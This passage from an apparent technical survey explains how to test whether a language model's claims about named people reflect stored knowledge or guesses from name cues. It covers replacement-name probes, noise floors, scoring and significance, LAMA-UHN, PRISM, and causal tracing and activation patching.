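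A more serious problem is that the model may not treat the replacement as a person. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put the names in short texts that could describe either a person or a thing, such as "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site". Adomite is a real surname that resembles the mineral adamite. GPT-5, from 2025, identified 97% of common first names as names, but 72% of the ambiguous ones and only 12% of those that resembled minerals.

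The researchers chose these names and texts to be confusing, and human volunteers recognized only about two thirds of the names they saw. Newer models in each family generally did better. Still, using a very rare name as the "unknown" one is risky. If the model takes the replacement for a mineral, claims about a person will disappear for a reason unrelated to stored knowledge, and the tester will record a false positive. A model can also recognize a name in one prompt and miss it in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent classifications for at least 10% of the names in every ambiguous category, even though the texts within a category were similar.

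The remedy is to check each replacement before using it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* asked the models under test to classify its names, and every model assigned them to the intended groups. A tester can likewise ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a string is a person's name and what sex and origin it suggests. The tester can also discard any name for which the model produces a correct biography.

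The names must also be spread evenly over the prompts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes a mistake in its own design. A fixed schedule gave certain pairs of names only to certain job applications, so differences between the applications looked like differences between the names. Assigning names at random or running every name with every prompt avoids this.

### Sampling and matching claims

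Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, but each name still needs more than one run because the output can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts.

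The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and the text then continues differently. When the researchers made the calculation independent of group size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

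The same experiment shows why a tester has to match claims by meaning. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a program that compares words would report a disagreement between two compatible claims. The tester should decide in advance how specific a claim must be to count.

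Names and pronouns cause a similar problem, because outputs about two people will differ in those words even when the rest is identical. Before comparing summaries, Steen and Markert replaced all names with neutral markers and all pronouns with forms of "they". Scoring longer outputs also requires splitting them into separate claims, which is harder than checking a one-word answer.

### The score

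The result of these steps is a probability for each name. If the model names Sweden in 18 of 20 answers about Lindgren, the estimate is 0.90. The score *G* compares this with the average for the replacement names:

*G* = ln P(claim | name) − ln [mean of P(claim | replacement name)]

Here P(claim | name) is the probability that the model makes the claim when the prompt contains that name, and ln is the natural logarithm. A template claim has a *G* of about 0, because the name makes no difference. A *G* of 1 means the claim is about 2.7 times as likely with the original name as with the replacements, and a negative *G* means it is less likely with the original name.

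*G* is closely related to *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together:

PMI(claim, name) = ln [P(claim, name) / (P(claim) × P(name))] = ln P(claim | name) − ln P(claim)

P(claim) is the average probability of the claim over all names that could fill the slot, weighted by how often each occurs. If the tester draws replacements at random from those names, the claim's mean probability across the replacements estimates P(claim), and *G* estimates PMI. If the replacements all have the same cues as the original name, the mean estimates P(claim | cues), and *G* measures what the name adds beyond the cues. The match with PMI is not exact because testers leave out names the model recognizes.

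This relationship makes it possible to split the total effect of a name in two:

ln [P(claim | name) / P(claim)] = ln [P(claim | cues) / P(claim)] + ln [P(claim | name) / P(claim | cues)]

The left side is the score against random names. On the right, the first term is the cues' contribution and the second is the score against matched names.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model completes "was born in" with "Sweden" at these rates:

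| Name in the prompt | Probability of "Sweden" |
|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren | 0.90 |
| Unknown Swedish names, on average | 0.60 |
| Random unknown names, on average | 0.02 |

The split is then:

- Total effect of the name: ln (0.90 / 0.02) = ln 45 = 3.81
- Effect of the name cue: ln (0.60 / 0.02) = ln 30 = 3.40
- Effect of the person: ln (0.90 / 0.60) = ln 1.5 = 0.41

Swapping Lindgren's name for random names gives a 45-fold difference, but almost all of that difference would appear for any Swedish name. Only a factor of 1.5 depends on Lindgren herself. A tester who used only random names might take the whole difference as evidence that the model's claim about her birthplace is grounded.

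The score measures how much the person adds to a guess from the name, so a good guess limits how high the score can be. Matched names already get a probability of 0.60, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score is ln(1 / 0.60) = 0.51. Lindgren's 0.41 is most of that maximum, so it doesn't show that the model knows little about Lindgren's birthplace. The proportions also depend on the scale. The name cue accounts for 89% of the total in logarithms, but 66% (0.58 of the 0.88) in plain probabilities.

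A claim that nobody could guess from the name gives a much clearer result. In another invented example, the model names *Pippi Longstocking* as a book by Lindgren with probability 0.80, and as a book by women with similar names with probability 0.001. The score is ln(0.80/0.001) = ln 800 ≈ 6.7.

The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead would let one replacement name with a probability near zero dominate the score. The average can still be zero. If 19 replacement names get 20 runs each and the claim never appears, the estimate is 0 out of 380 and *G* is infinite. A common fix is to add one imaginary output with the claim and one without it, which makes the estimate 1/382. If the probability for the original name is 0.90, *G* is then about 5.8, but this only shows that the effect is too large to measure with 380 outputs.

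Counting outputs works with any model, but it discards information when the model's probabilities are available. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the gender in professional biographies and had Qwen3-32B decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a small but clear shift. Hardly any answers changed, because the model usually favored one profession strongly. The share that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after rewording alone. But companies often withhold these probabilities, and the probability of the next token isn't much use for a claim that the model can word in many ways.

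### The noise floor

A swap needs a baseline because a model's answer can change even when the name stays the same. Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays for Adam Kalai from DeepSeek-V3 (03-07, 15-06 and 01-01). If a tester had asked once about Kalai and once about a stranger, and had received the first two of these dates, the tester might have called the claim grounded because it changed with the name.

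The *noise floor* is how much outputs vary when the person stays the same, and a swap is informative only if its effect exceeds that floor. For Kalai's birthday, the floor is as high as it can be, since no two answers agreed. Repeated sampling would show this clearly. If the model is equally likely to pick any date, each date has a probability of about 1/365 under every name, so *G* is 0.

Nghiem and colleagues had four models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. They ran each case twice with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices) to measure how much the summaries varied when the name stayed the same. The first three sentences, which summarized the applicant's experience, stayed largely the same whatever the name. The last sentence, which assessed how well the applicant suited the job, varied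 more.

The researchers used the seed runs to decide what counted as a large change in that sentence. They set the threshold at the level that only 5% of same-name differences exceeded. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused a large change, changing only the seed had also caused one. If the two had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%. Most of the large name effects thus occurred where the model's wording was already unstable. A tester should therefore measure the noise floor separately for each prompt, because an average over many prompts will be too low for the unstable ones.

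Rerunning the same prompt measures only part of the noise, because a swap also alters the text and models can respond to almost any alteration. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. They then reworded one sentence in each question without changing its meaning, and the model changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

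The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. The same researchers repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models decided how to handle patients' complaints. They changed either the patient's gender or the style of the text, and tested 24 combinations of change, decision and model. The effect exceeded the variation from rerunning the prompt in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those it did not exceed the effect of rewording.

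A name is only a few tokens, so a fair control for a name swap has to reword only a few tokens too. Larger rewordings can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* uses edits of about the right size, such as changing "dedicated" to "committed" while keeping the person's name.

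This baseline can also be too strict. A rewording may subtly change the meaning, especially in a medical text, which raises the baseline and hides real effects. Many of the comparisons used only 100 patient descriptions. But the method still detects strong effects. When the researchers changed the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

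Most of this evidence comes from research on bias, where the effects are often small. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A stored fact should behave more like the question about whether the patient is male. If the model names *Pippi Longstocking* in 80% of answers about Lindgren and in none about other women, the difference is well above any plausible noise floor. The noise floor matters more for vague claims, such as "a natural leader", whose probability may change by only a few percentage points.

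Another common error in comparing a swap with its floor is to report the gap between the highest and lowest results over several names, but measure noise as the difference between two runs of one prompt. Even if the names have no effect, the gap among six results is larger than the gap between two, because six draws have more chances to include an extreme one. Morla and colleagues calculated that for normally distributed noise it is 2.25 times as large on average, and for ten names 2.73 times. An earlier draft of their own paper made this mistake, reporting a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity between groups when almost all of it came from the comparison. Comparing six names with six runs of the same prompt avoids the problem.

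### How many swaps

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the name makes no difference. The simplest way to get one is to rank the names by how often the model makes the claim:

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*)

Here *m* is the number of replacement names, and *b* is the number of those names for which the model makes the claim at least as often as it does for the original. If Lindgren comes first among 20 names, *b* is 0, *m* is 19 and *p* is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest *p* possible with 19 swaps, because if the names are interchangeable, each has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. With five swaps, *p* can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the difference is. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 swaps.

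Testing several claims requires even more replacement names. If a tester checks 20 template claims at the 0.05 level, an average of one will pass by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of claims, which gives 0.0025 and requires at least 399 replacement names. Testing a few claims chosen in advance may be more sensible.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same formula to outputs instead of names. They generate equal numbers of outputs from two prompts and measure how similar the outputs are within and between the two sets. Then they shuffle the outputs between the sets *m* times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original ones. Shuffling requires no new outputs, so it takes much less computation than adding names.

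A name swap tests only whether the outputs for two particular names differ, so an overconfident model that guesses differently about two strangers would pass.

Ranking names can fail for the same reason. The tester picked the claim because the model made it about the original person, which gives that name an advantage over the others. To treat all 20 names the same way, the tester can take the model's most common answer for each name, score it against the other 19 names, and then rank the 20 scores. If the model confidently invents a different university for every person it has no information about, all 20 scores will be high and the original will not stand out. The ranking still assumes that the original name differs from the replacements only in the model's information about the person, which is another reason to match the names carefully.

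### How often a "grounded" verdict is right

A low *p*-value is not the probability that a claim is a template. That probability also depends on how common grounded claims are among the claims tested. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 claims are grounded. Suppose also that the test correctly identifies 90% of the grounded claims (its *sensitivity*) and 80% of the others (its *specificity*). These numbers are invented, and they give the following results:

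| | Verdict "grounded" | Verdict "template" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is grounded | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Claim is not grounded | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| **Total** | **410** | **590** | **1,000** |

Of the 410 "grounded" verdicts, 270 (about 66%) are right and the other 140 are false positives. The "template" verdicts are much more reliable, with 560 of 590 (95%) right.

How reliable the same test's "grounded" verdicts are depends heavily on the people being tested. If 80% of the claims are grounded, as might be true of basic facts about celebrities, 95% of the "grounded" verdicts are right, but if only 5% of the claims are grounded, as might be true of detailed claims about private individuals, 19% of those verdicts are right.

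Testers rarely know how often a model guesses, but they can sometimes estimate it. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its main training. This is only a rough guide to guessing because it measures errors, and a grounded claim can also be wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity are easier to measure because a tester can create cases with known answers. Morla and colleagues planted a large bias in their data to confirm that their method would find it. For stored knowledge, a tester could train a small model on invented people, as Zucchet and colleagues did, and run the swap test on people inside and outside the training data.

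When grounded claims are in the minority, improving specificity helps most. In the example with 30% grounded claims, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the share of "grounded" verdicts that are correct only from 66% to 68%. Raising specificity from 80% to 95% instead increases it to 89%. Matched replacements improve specificity because they stop the test from counting a guess based on a Swedish name as knowledge of Astrid Lindgren.

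## Replacement probes for single stored facts

One-word facts, such as a person's birthplace or native language, are the easiest claims to test because databases contain thousands of them and a program can score the answers. The early tests used no swaps, and researchers took a right answer as evidence that the model had stored the fact.

### Fill-in-the-blank questions and helpful names

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues released LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions for models such as BERT, which can predict a missing word anywhere in a sentence. Each question comes from a database entry with a subject, a relation and an answer. For example, the entry for the French actor Jean Marais becomes "The native language of Jean Marais is ___", and BERT fills the blank from a list of about 21,000 words. BERT did about as well as a database that software had extracted from text, and Petroni and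 colleagues speculated that models might become an alternative to such databases.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a quiz contestant who seems to guess people's native languages from their names. The contestant correctly answers "French" for Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. BERT gave the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, it answered Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

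All five actors speak French, so a model that had stored their languages would answer "French" for each of them. BERT gives that answer only for Marais. A tester who treated these questions as a series of name swaps could easily mistake the change in answers for evidence that BERT has information about Marais.

The researchers removed questions with helpful names in two steps. They deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions. Then, for seven relations about people, they had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and the same sentence about "Marais", changing "language" to "city" or "country" where needed. If the correct answer was among BERT's top three completions for either part of the name, they deleted the question. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN,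 for "unhelpful names". The smaller of two BERT models got these percentages right:

| Questions | All of LAMA | Without answers inside the name | Also without answers suggested by the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations, on average | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 72.1 | 45.8 |
| Language used | 65.0 | 65.0 | 37.7 |
| Place of death | 27.9 | 28.2 | 15.5 |
| Birthplace | 21.1 | 20.6 | 9.8 |

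The overall drop of 9 points comes mostly from questions like the one about the Apple Watch, because most of LAMA's relations aren't about people. For questions about people, the name cue matters much more. The published figures imply that BERT correctly answered about 92% of the native-language questions that the name filter deleted, compared with 46% of those it left. For birthplaces, the figures are about 59% and 10%.

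BERT may still have stored the facts in the deleted questions. For example, it might have stored that Tommy Nilsson speaks Swedish and also associated the name "Nilsson" with Swedish. Poerner and colleagues deleted such questions because a right answer could come from either.

The remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons. To check this, we can look at a version of BERT that received a code for the person instead of the name. The code was derived from Wikipedia's text and links and didn't reveal how the name was spelled. On native languages, this version's score fell only from 85.8% to 81.9%, so most of the ordinary model's 26-point drop was probably due to the missing name cue. On birthplaces, it fell from 26.4% to 20.3%, about half the ordinary model's drop, so some of the deleted birthplace questions may have been easier even without the name.

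Later models designed to store more facts show a similar drop. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) collects results for six of them, which scored 6 to 9 percentage points lower on the largest part of LAMA-UHN than on the same part of LAMA.

### Questions without a subject

The rest of the sentence can suggest an answer too. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this by swapping the subject for a placeholder. They gave the larger BERT model the words "was born in" with a blank on each side, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer for the second blank.

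They then compared these probabilities with the model's answers to questions that did name a subject. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, which means that BERT's answers as a whole tended to favor the same cities with and without names. The correlation doesn't measure how often hiding a particular person's name would leave the answer unchanged.

The same researchers also built WIKI-UNI, a set of questions about the same 41 relations in which every possible answer is equally common. In LAMA a few answers, such as large cities, are correct very often. A model that relied on stored facts would spread its answers more evenly on WIKI-UNI, but BERT hardly did:

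| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48% | 8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five most common answers | 58% | 52% |
| Questions BERT answered correctly | 30% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy fell by nearly half because the answers it gave most often were no longer the most common correct ones. It still got 16% right, far more than if it had always given the most common answer, so the subject had some effect on its predictions. Cao and colleagues describe this as guessing from the sentence pattern, with a moderate influence from the subject.

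Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts. They argued that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because the model may have stored a fact but fail to produce it for that wording. Cao and colleagues found another reason for the higher scores. The better prompts were those that, even with no subject filled in, led the model towards answers that are common in LAMA. For example, on questions about where people had worked, the prompt "used to work in" got 11% right, while "was born in" got 40%.

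People often work where they were born, so the model's answer to the second prompt may also reflect real information about them. Both explanations can be true, and accuracy on LAMA can't show how much each contributes.

### PRISM's four kinds of prediction

Saynova and colleagues combined these ideas in PRISM, a procedure for building test sets that each contain a single kind of prediction. It applies three criteria in order:

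1. *Fact completion.* The prompt states part of a fact, and the model's next word is the right type of answer, such as a place after "was born in". If not, the prediction is *generic text*.
2. *Confidence.* The model gives the same answer when the question is worded differently. If not, the prediction is *guesswork*.
3. *No heuristics.* The answer doesn't come from a shortcut, such as a name cue. If it does, the prediction is *heuristic recall*. Otherwise it is *exact recall*.

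The researchers built separate sets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because each model has its own stored facts and shortcuts. They used seven relations: birthplace, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of foundation and "capital of". Each relation had at least five wordings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". They considered the model's top three predictions for every prompt.

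| Kind of prediction | How the researchers found examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences, cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects; the answer appears for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristic recall | Invented subjects; the answer appears for at least five wordings, and exactly one type of shortcut could explain it | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
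| Exact recall | Popular real subjects; the correct answer appears for at least five wordings, and no known shortcut could explain it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

"Obscure" and "popular" mean below and above a score of 1,000, based on views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019. Earlier research had found that page views strongly predict whether a model has memorized a fact. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds by inspecting examples. They left out answers that appeared for two to four wordings, since they wanted the sets to be clean and did not need them to be complete.

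Three filters detect shortcuts. The first flags any answer that overlaps with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL wrote that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell". The second, adapted from the filter behind LAMA-UHN, detects answers cued by the name. The researchers had the model complete "is a common name in the following country:" (or "city") after the subject's name, and flagged an answer if it was among the top ten completions. The third detects prompt bias, where the sentence pattern suggests the answer. The researchers replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and again checked the top ten. For example, "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" produced "Canada", and this filter traced the answer to the sentence rather than the name.

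For heuristic recall, the researchers needed subjects that the model could not know. They took 1,000 fantasy names from a website that generates names, along with 200 each that sounded German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese, and discarded any that exactly matched an entry in the Wikidata database. They also generated names of towns, companies, bands and other subjects. GPT-2 XL gave the same answer across five wordings for 1,868 of these invented cases. A consistent answer can therefore still be a guess from the name or the sentence, so rewording a question cannot replace a swap.

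The filters missed some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made another 1,771 confident predictions that no filter flagged, but these must also have come from some shortcut because the subjects were invented. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. A surname can suggest its most famous bearer as well as a nationality, so a tester who replaces a philosopher's name should avoid the surnames of other philosophers.

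PRISM's strictness also excludes many ordinary facts. GPT-2 XL's exact-recall set has 1,322 prompts but covers only 191 facts. The answer "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren would probably not qualify as exact recall because the name suggests it, and it couldn't count as heuristic recall because Lindgren is real. PRISM supplies clear examples for studying models, but it doesn't show whether a model used its information about Lindgren.

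### An audit of 1,209 facts

Saynova and colleagues checked 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues selected these facts by having GPT-2 XL continue each prompt, and counted a fact as known if the correct answer appeared before any other capitalized word. Under this rule, as in LAMA, a correct answer counts as a stored fact.

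Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 facts as probably relying on shortcuts. The sentence pattern alone suggested the answer in 335, the name alone in 155, and both in 20. Only 205 of the 1,209 facts involved a person's name and a relation for which the team could check name cues, and they found a cue in 175 (85%).

About 172 of the 365 facts that they considered too obscure for the model to have memorized also belong to this group, so roughly 703 of the 1,209 facts (58%) have at least one problem. Another 478 (40%) passed both checks, and the few that remain have no popularity score.

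A flag shows only that a shortcut was available, and the model may also have stored the fact. But some of the 478 may be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has one wording per fact and the researchers could not check whether the answers were stable. They also found eight prompts containing "not" where the dataset counted the usual answer as correct, such as "medicine" for the field that a medical association's expertise is *not* in. The audit shows that a right answer was weak evidence of knowledge for most of the facts, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL knew only 40% of them.

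### Moving the swap inside the model

Meng and colleagues had used these facts to study where in the model a stored fact affects the answer. Their method, *causal tracing*, compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the *clean run*, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, so the model can no longer read it properly.
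3. In the *restored run*, they keep the noise but put one saved state back. If the original answer becomes more likely again, that state carried information that the answer depends on.

Two differences in the probability of the original answer summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect requires only the model's output, so it resembles an ordinary swap with noise in place of a new name. The indirect effect is specific to one place in the model, so the researchers repeat the restored run for every token and layer to map which places matter.

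In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers use the name to look up stored facts, and later descriptions of how a model gets from a name to a fact are partly based on this result.

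Individual maps could look quite different. GPT-2 XL's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame". In another case no part of the name was decisive, and the model apparently guessed that the subject played the piano because the prompt contained the word "performing". Tracing, unlike the answer alone, gave a hint that this was a template claim.

Even the total effect can expose template claims. When Saynova and colleagues added noise to the names in the 1,209 facts, the original answer became more likely in 22 cases. In another 37, its probability fell by less than 40%. These prompts included "professionally plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is almost the only possible answer, and "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL completed with "Islam" every time it appeared in the dataset.

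Meng and colleagues also tried to change stored facts directly. They edited one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL to change the model's answer about a given subject, for example to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Across 10,000 test statements, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time. This comes closer than a name swap to the ideal experiment of keeping the name and changing the fact. It shows that a layer can determine an answer, but it doesn't show that the original answer came from that layer, because the same edit could insert a fact about a person for whom the model had previously guessed.

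### Noise or another name

Researchers can also corrupt the prompt by replacing the name with another. Copying internal states between two runs is called *activation patching*, and causal tracing is one version of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate name replacement with two landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researchers copy one part of the internal state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model then answers "Paris", that part carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

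They recommend measuring the result by *logits*, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The logit difference is

*D* = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = ln [P(Paris) / P(Rome)]

Like the score *G*, it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, but it compares two answers for one name, while *G* compares one answer across names. The share of the original preference that a copied state restores is

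(*D* patched − *D* Colosseum) / (*D* Eiffel Tower − *D* Colosseum)

For example, suppose *D* is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum, and 2 after copying. The share is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A share of 0 means copying had no effect, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the preference for Paris.

The choice between noise and another name changes the findings. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of matching prompts and repeated the search for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. With noise, they found the same clear peak in the middle layers as Meng and colleagues, but it was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced names, depending on how many layers they restored together.

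They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, because the model never encountered such input in training. Their evidence comes from a simpler task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some attention components copy the correct name to the output, and on ordinary prompts they directed 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" became the right answer, the components worked normally with the roles reversed. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the components spread their attention over both names, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

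Restoring the signal that normally guides these components then fully repaired the answer in the prompts with replaced names, but only about half repaired it in the prompts with noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing names whenever possible, though they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

Their results also depend on the measure. With replaced names, the total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times with the logit difference. This discrepancy makes it less certain that the model looks up facts mainly at the end of a name.

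Activation patching with names requires two names with the same number of tokens, so that each state has a counterpart in the other run. The names also need different answers, which rules out some of the matched replacements that suit an output test. If Astrid Lindgren were exchanged for an unknown woman with a Swedish name, the model would probably answer "Sweden" in both runs, leaving no difference to trace. A better pair would be Daniel Ceccaldi and an Italian speaker with an equally Italian-sounding name. If a model correctly answers "French" for one and "Italian" for the other, the copied state must carry something more specific to the person than the name cue, which is about the same in both runs.

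### What each replacement isolates

A state has an effect only if it differs between the two runs in a way that matters to the answer, so the choice of replacement determines what the experiment can find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of examining models, use this deliberately. In one of their prompts, Nick and John visit a car dealership together, and the text breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". The model should continue with "John". To answer, it can track which name occurs twice (*identity*) and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause (*position*). The benchmark supplies eight alternatives for each prompt:

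| The three names, in order | Identity of the repeated name | Position of the repeated name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, John, Nick (original) | Nick | First | John |
| John, Nick, Nick | Same | Changed | John |
| John, Nick, John | Changed | Same | Nick |
| Nick, John, John | Changed | Changed | Nick |
| Max, Fred, Max | Changed | Same | Fred |
| Fred, Max, Max | Changed | Changed | Fred |
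| Max, Fred, Fred | Changed | Changed | Max |
| Fred, Max, Fred | Changed | Same | Max |
| Nick, John, Bob | No name repeats | No name repeats | None |

Suppose a researcher copies a state from the run with "John, Nick, Nick" into the original run. The repeated name is Nick in both runs and only its position differs, so an effect on the answer suggests that the state carries position. With "John, Nick, John", the position is the same but the repeated name differs, so an effect suggests that the state carries the name's identity. "Nick, John, John" changes both, so an effect doesn't show which one the state carries.

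Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small keeps information about a name's position partly separate from information about its identity. Of four attention components that discourage the model from repeating a name, three best matched the position signal and the fourth matched the identity signal. Selecting parts of the components' output separated the signals better than using whole components.

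This task involves no stored facts, because the prompt supplies every name that the model needs. For stored facts, the benchmark uses cities. A model completes prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", and researchers try to replace one attribute of the city (its country, continent or language) with another city's, while leaving the other two unchanged. The best method, at the best layer, produced the intended answer in these shares of cases:

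| Model | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 64% | 70% |

Copying the whole state did worse, at 53% to 62%, because it brings along all of the other city's attributes. The same problem would arise with people. If a researcher copies everything the model computed from Michael Jordan's name, the model may answer "basketball" because it received that fact, or because it received "famous American athlete" and guessed. The researcher could distinguish the two only with a more selective copy.

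### Recall, shortcuts and guesses under tracing

With PRISM's sets, Saynova and colleagues could check whether different kinds of prediction also look different inside the model. They ran causal tracing with noise on 1,000 examples of each kind. They also blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For GPT-2 XL they found:

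| Kind of prediction | Where restoring a state helped most | Largest fall when they blocked attention to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the name | 80% |
| Heuristic recall | No place stood out | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt | 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt | 7% |

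Only exact recall clearly showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues described. This supports their account of how a model retrieves a fact, because the pattern was strongest where the evidence of stored knowledge was best. The two Llama 2 models gave similar tracing results.

An average over many facts can hide these differences. When the researchers mixed roughly equal numbers of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses, the average looked much like exact recall, even though about two thirds of the examples were shortcuts or guesses. A strong average effect at the name therefore doesn't show that a model recalled most of the facts in a collection.

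The figure for heuristic recall is puzzling. If GPT-2 XL assigns Hirashima Hideyoshi to Japan because of the name, blocking the name should matter. But when the researchers analyzed the two main shortcuts separately, the probability fell only slightly for answers that came from a name cue, and it rose for answers that came from the sentence pattern. The name cue may reach the answer by several routes, so that blocking a few layers isn't enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is the case. A small effect in such a test therefore doesn't prove that the name played no part.

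The researchers also trained a small network to identify the kind of prediction from its tracing pattern. It was right 73% to 78% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it labeled 225 of 1,000 test examples as exact recall, and 180 of these (80%) were correct. It also mislabeled 52 of the 250 actual examples of exact recall as heuristic recall. The method is therefore more useful for comparing groups of claims than for judging one claim about one person.

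However, PRISM's sets differ in more than the kind of prediction. Exact recall uses popular, real subjects, heuristic recall uses invented ones, and generic text uses sentences from Wikipedia. Some of the differences inside the model may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is or how confident the model is, rather than how it reached the answer. When the researchers repeated the tracing on low-probability predictions, the last token of the prompt mattered more, which is a sign that confidence affects the results. A cleaner comparison would use the same familiar people in every set and vary only whether the name suggests the answer.

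### What tracing adds to an output test

If a model says that both Lindgren and an unknown Margit Sandell were born in Sweden, an output test can't show whether the model recalled Lindgren's birthplace or guessed both times. Tracing could provide evidence of recall if the answer about Lindgren depended strongly on the middle layers at the end of the name and the answer about Sandell did not. Tracing would help most with claims that a tester can't replace with something harder to guess.

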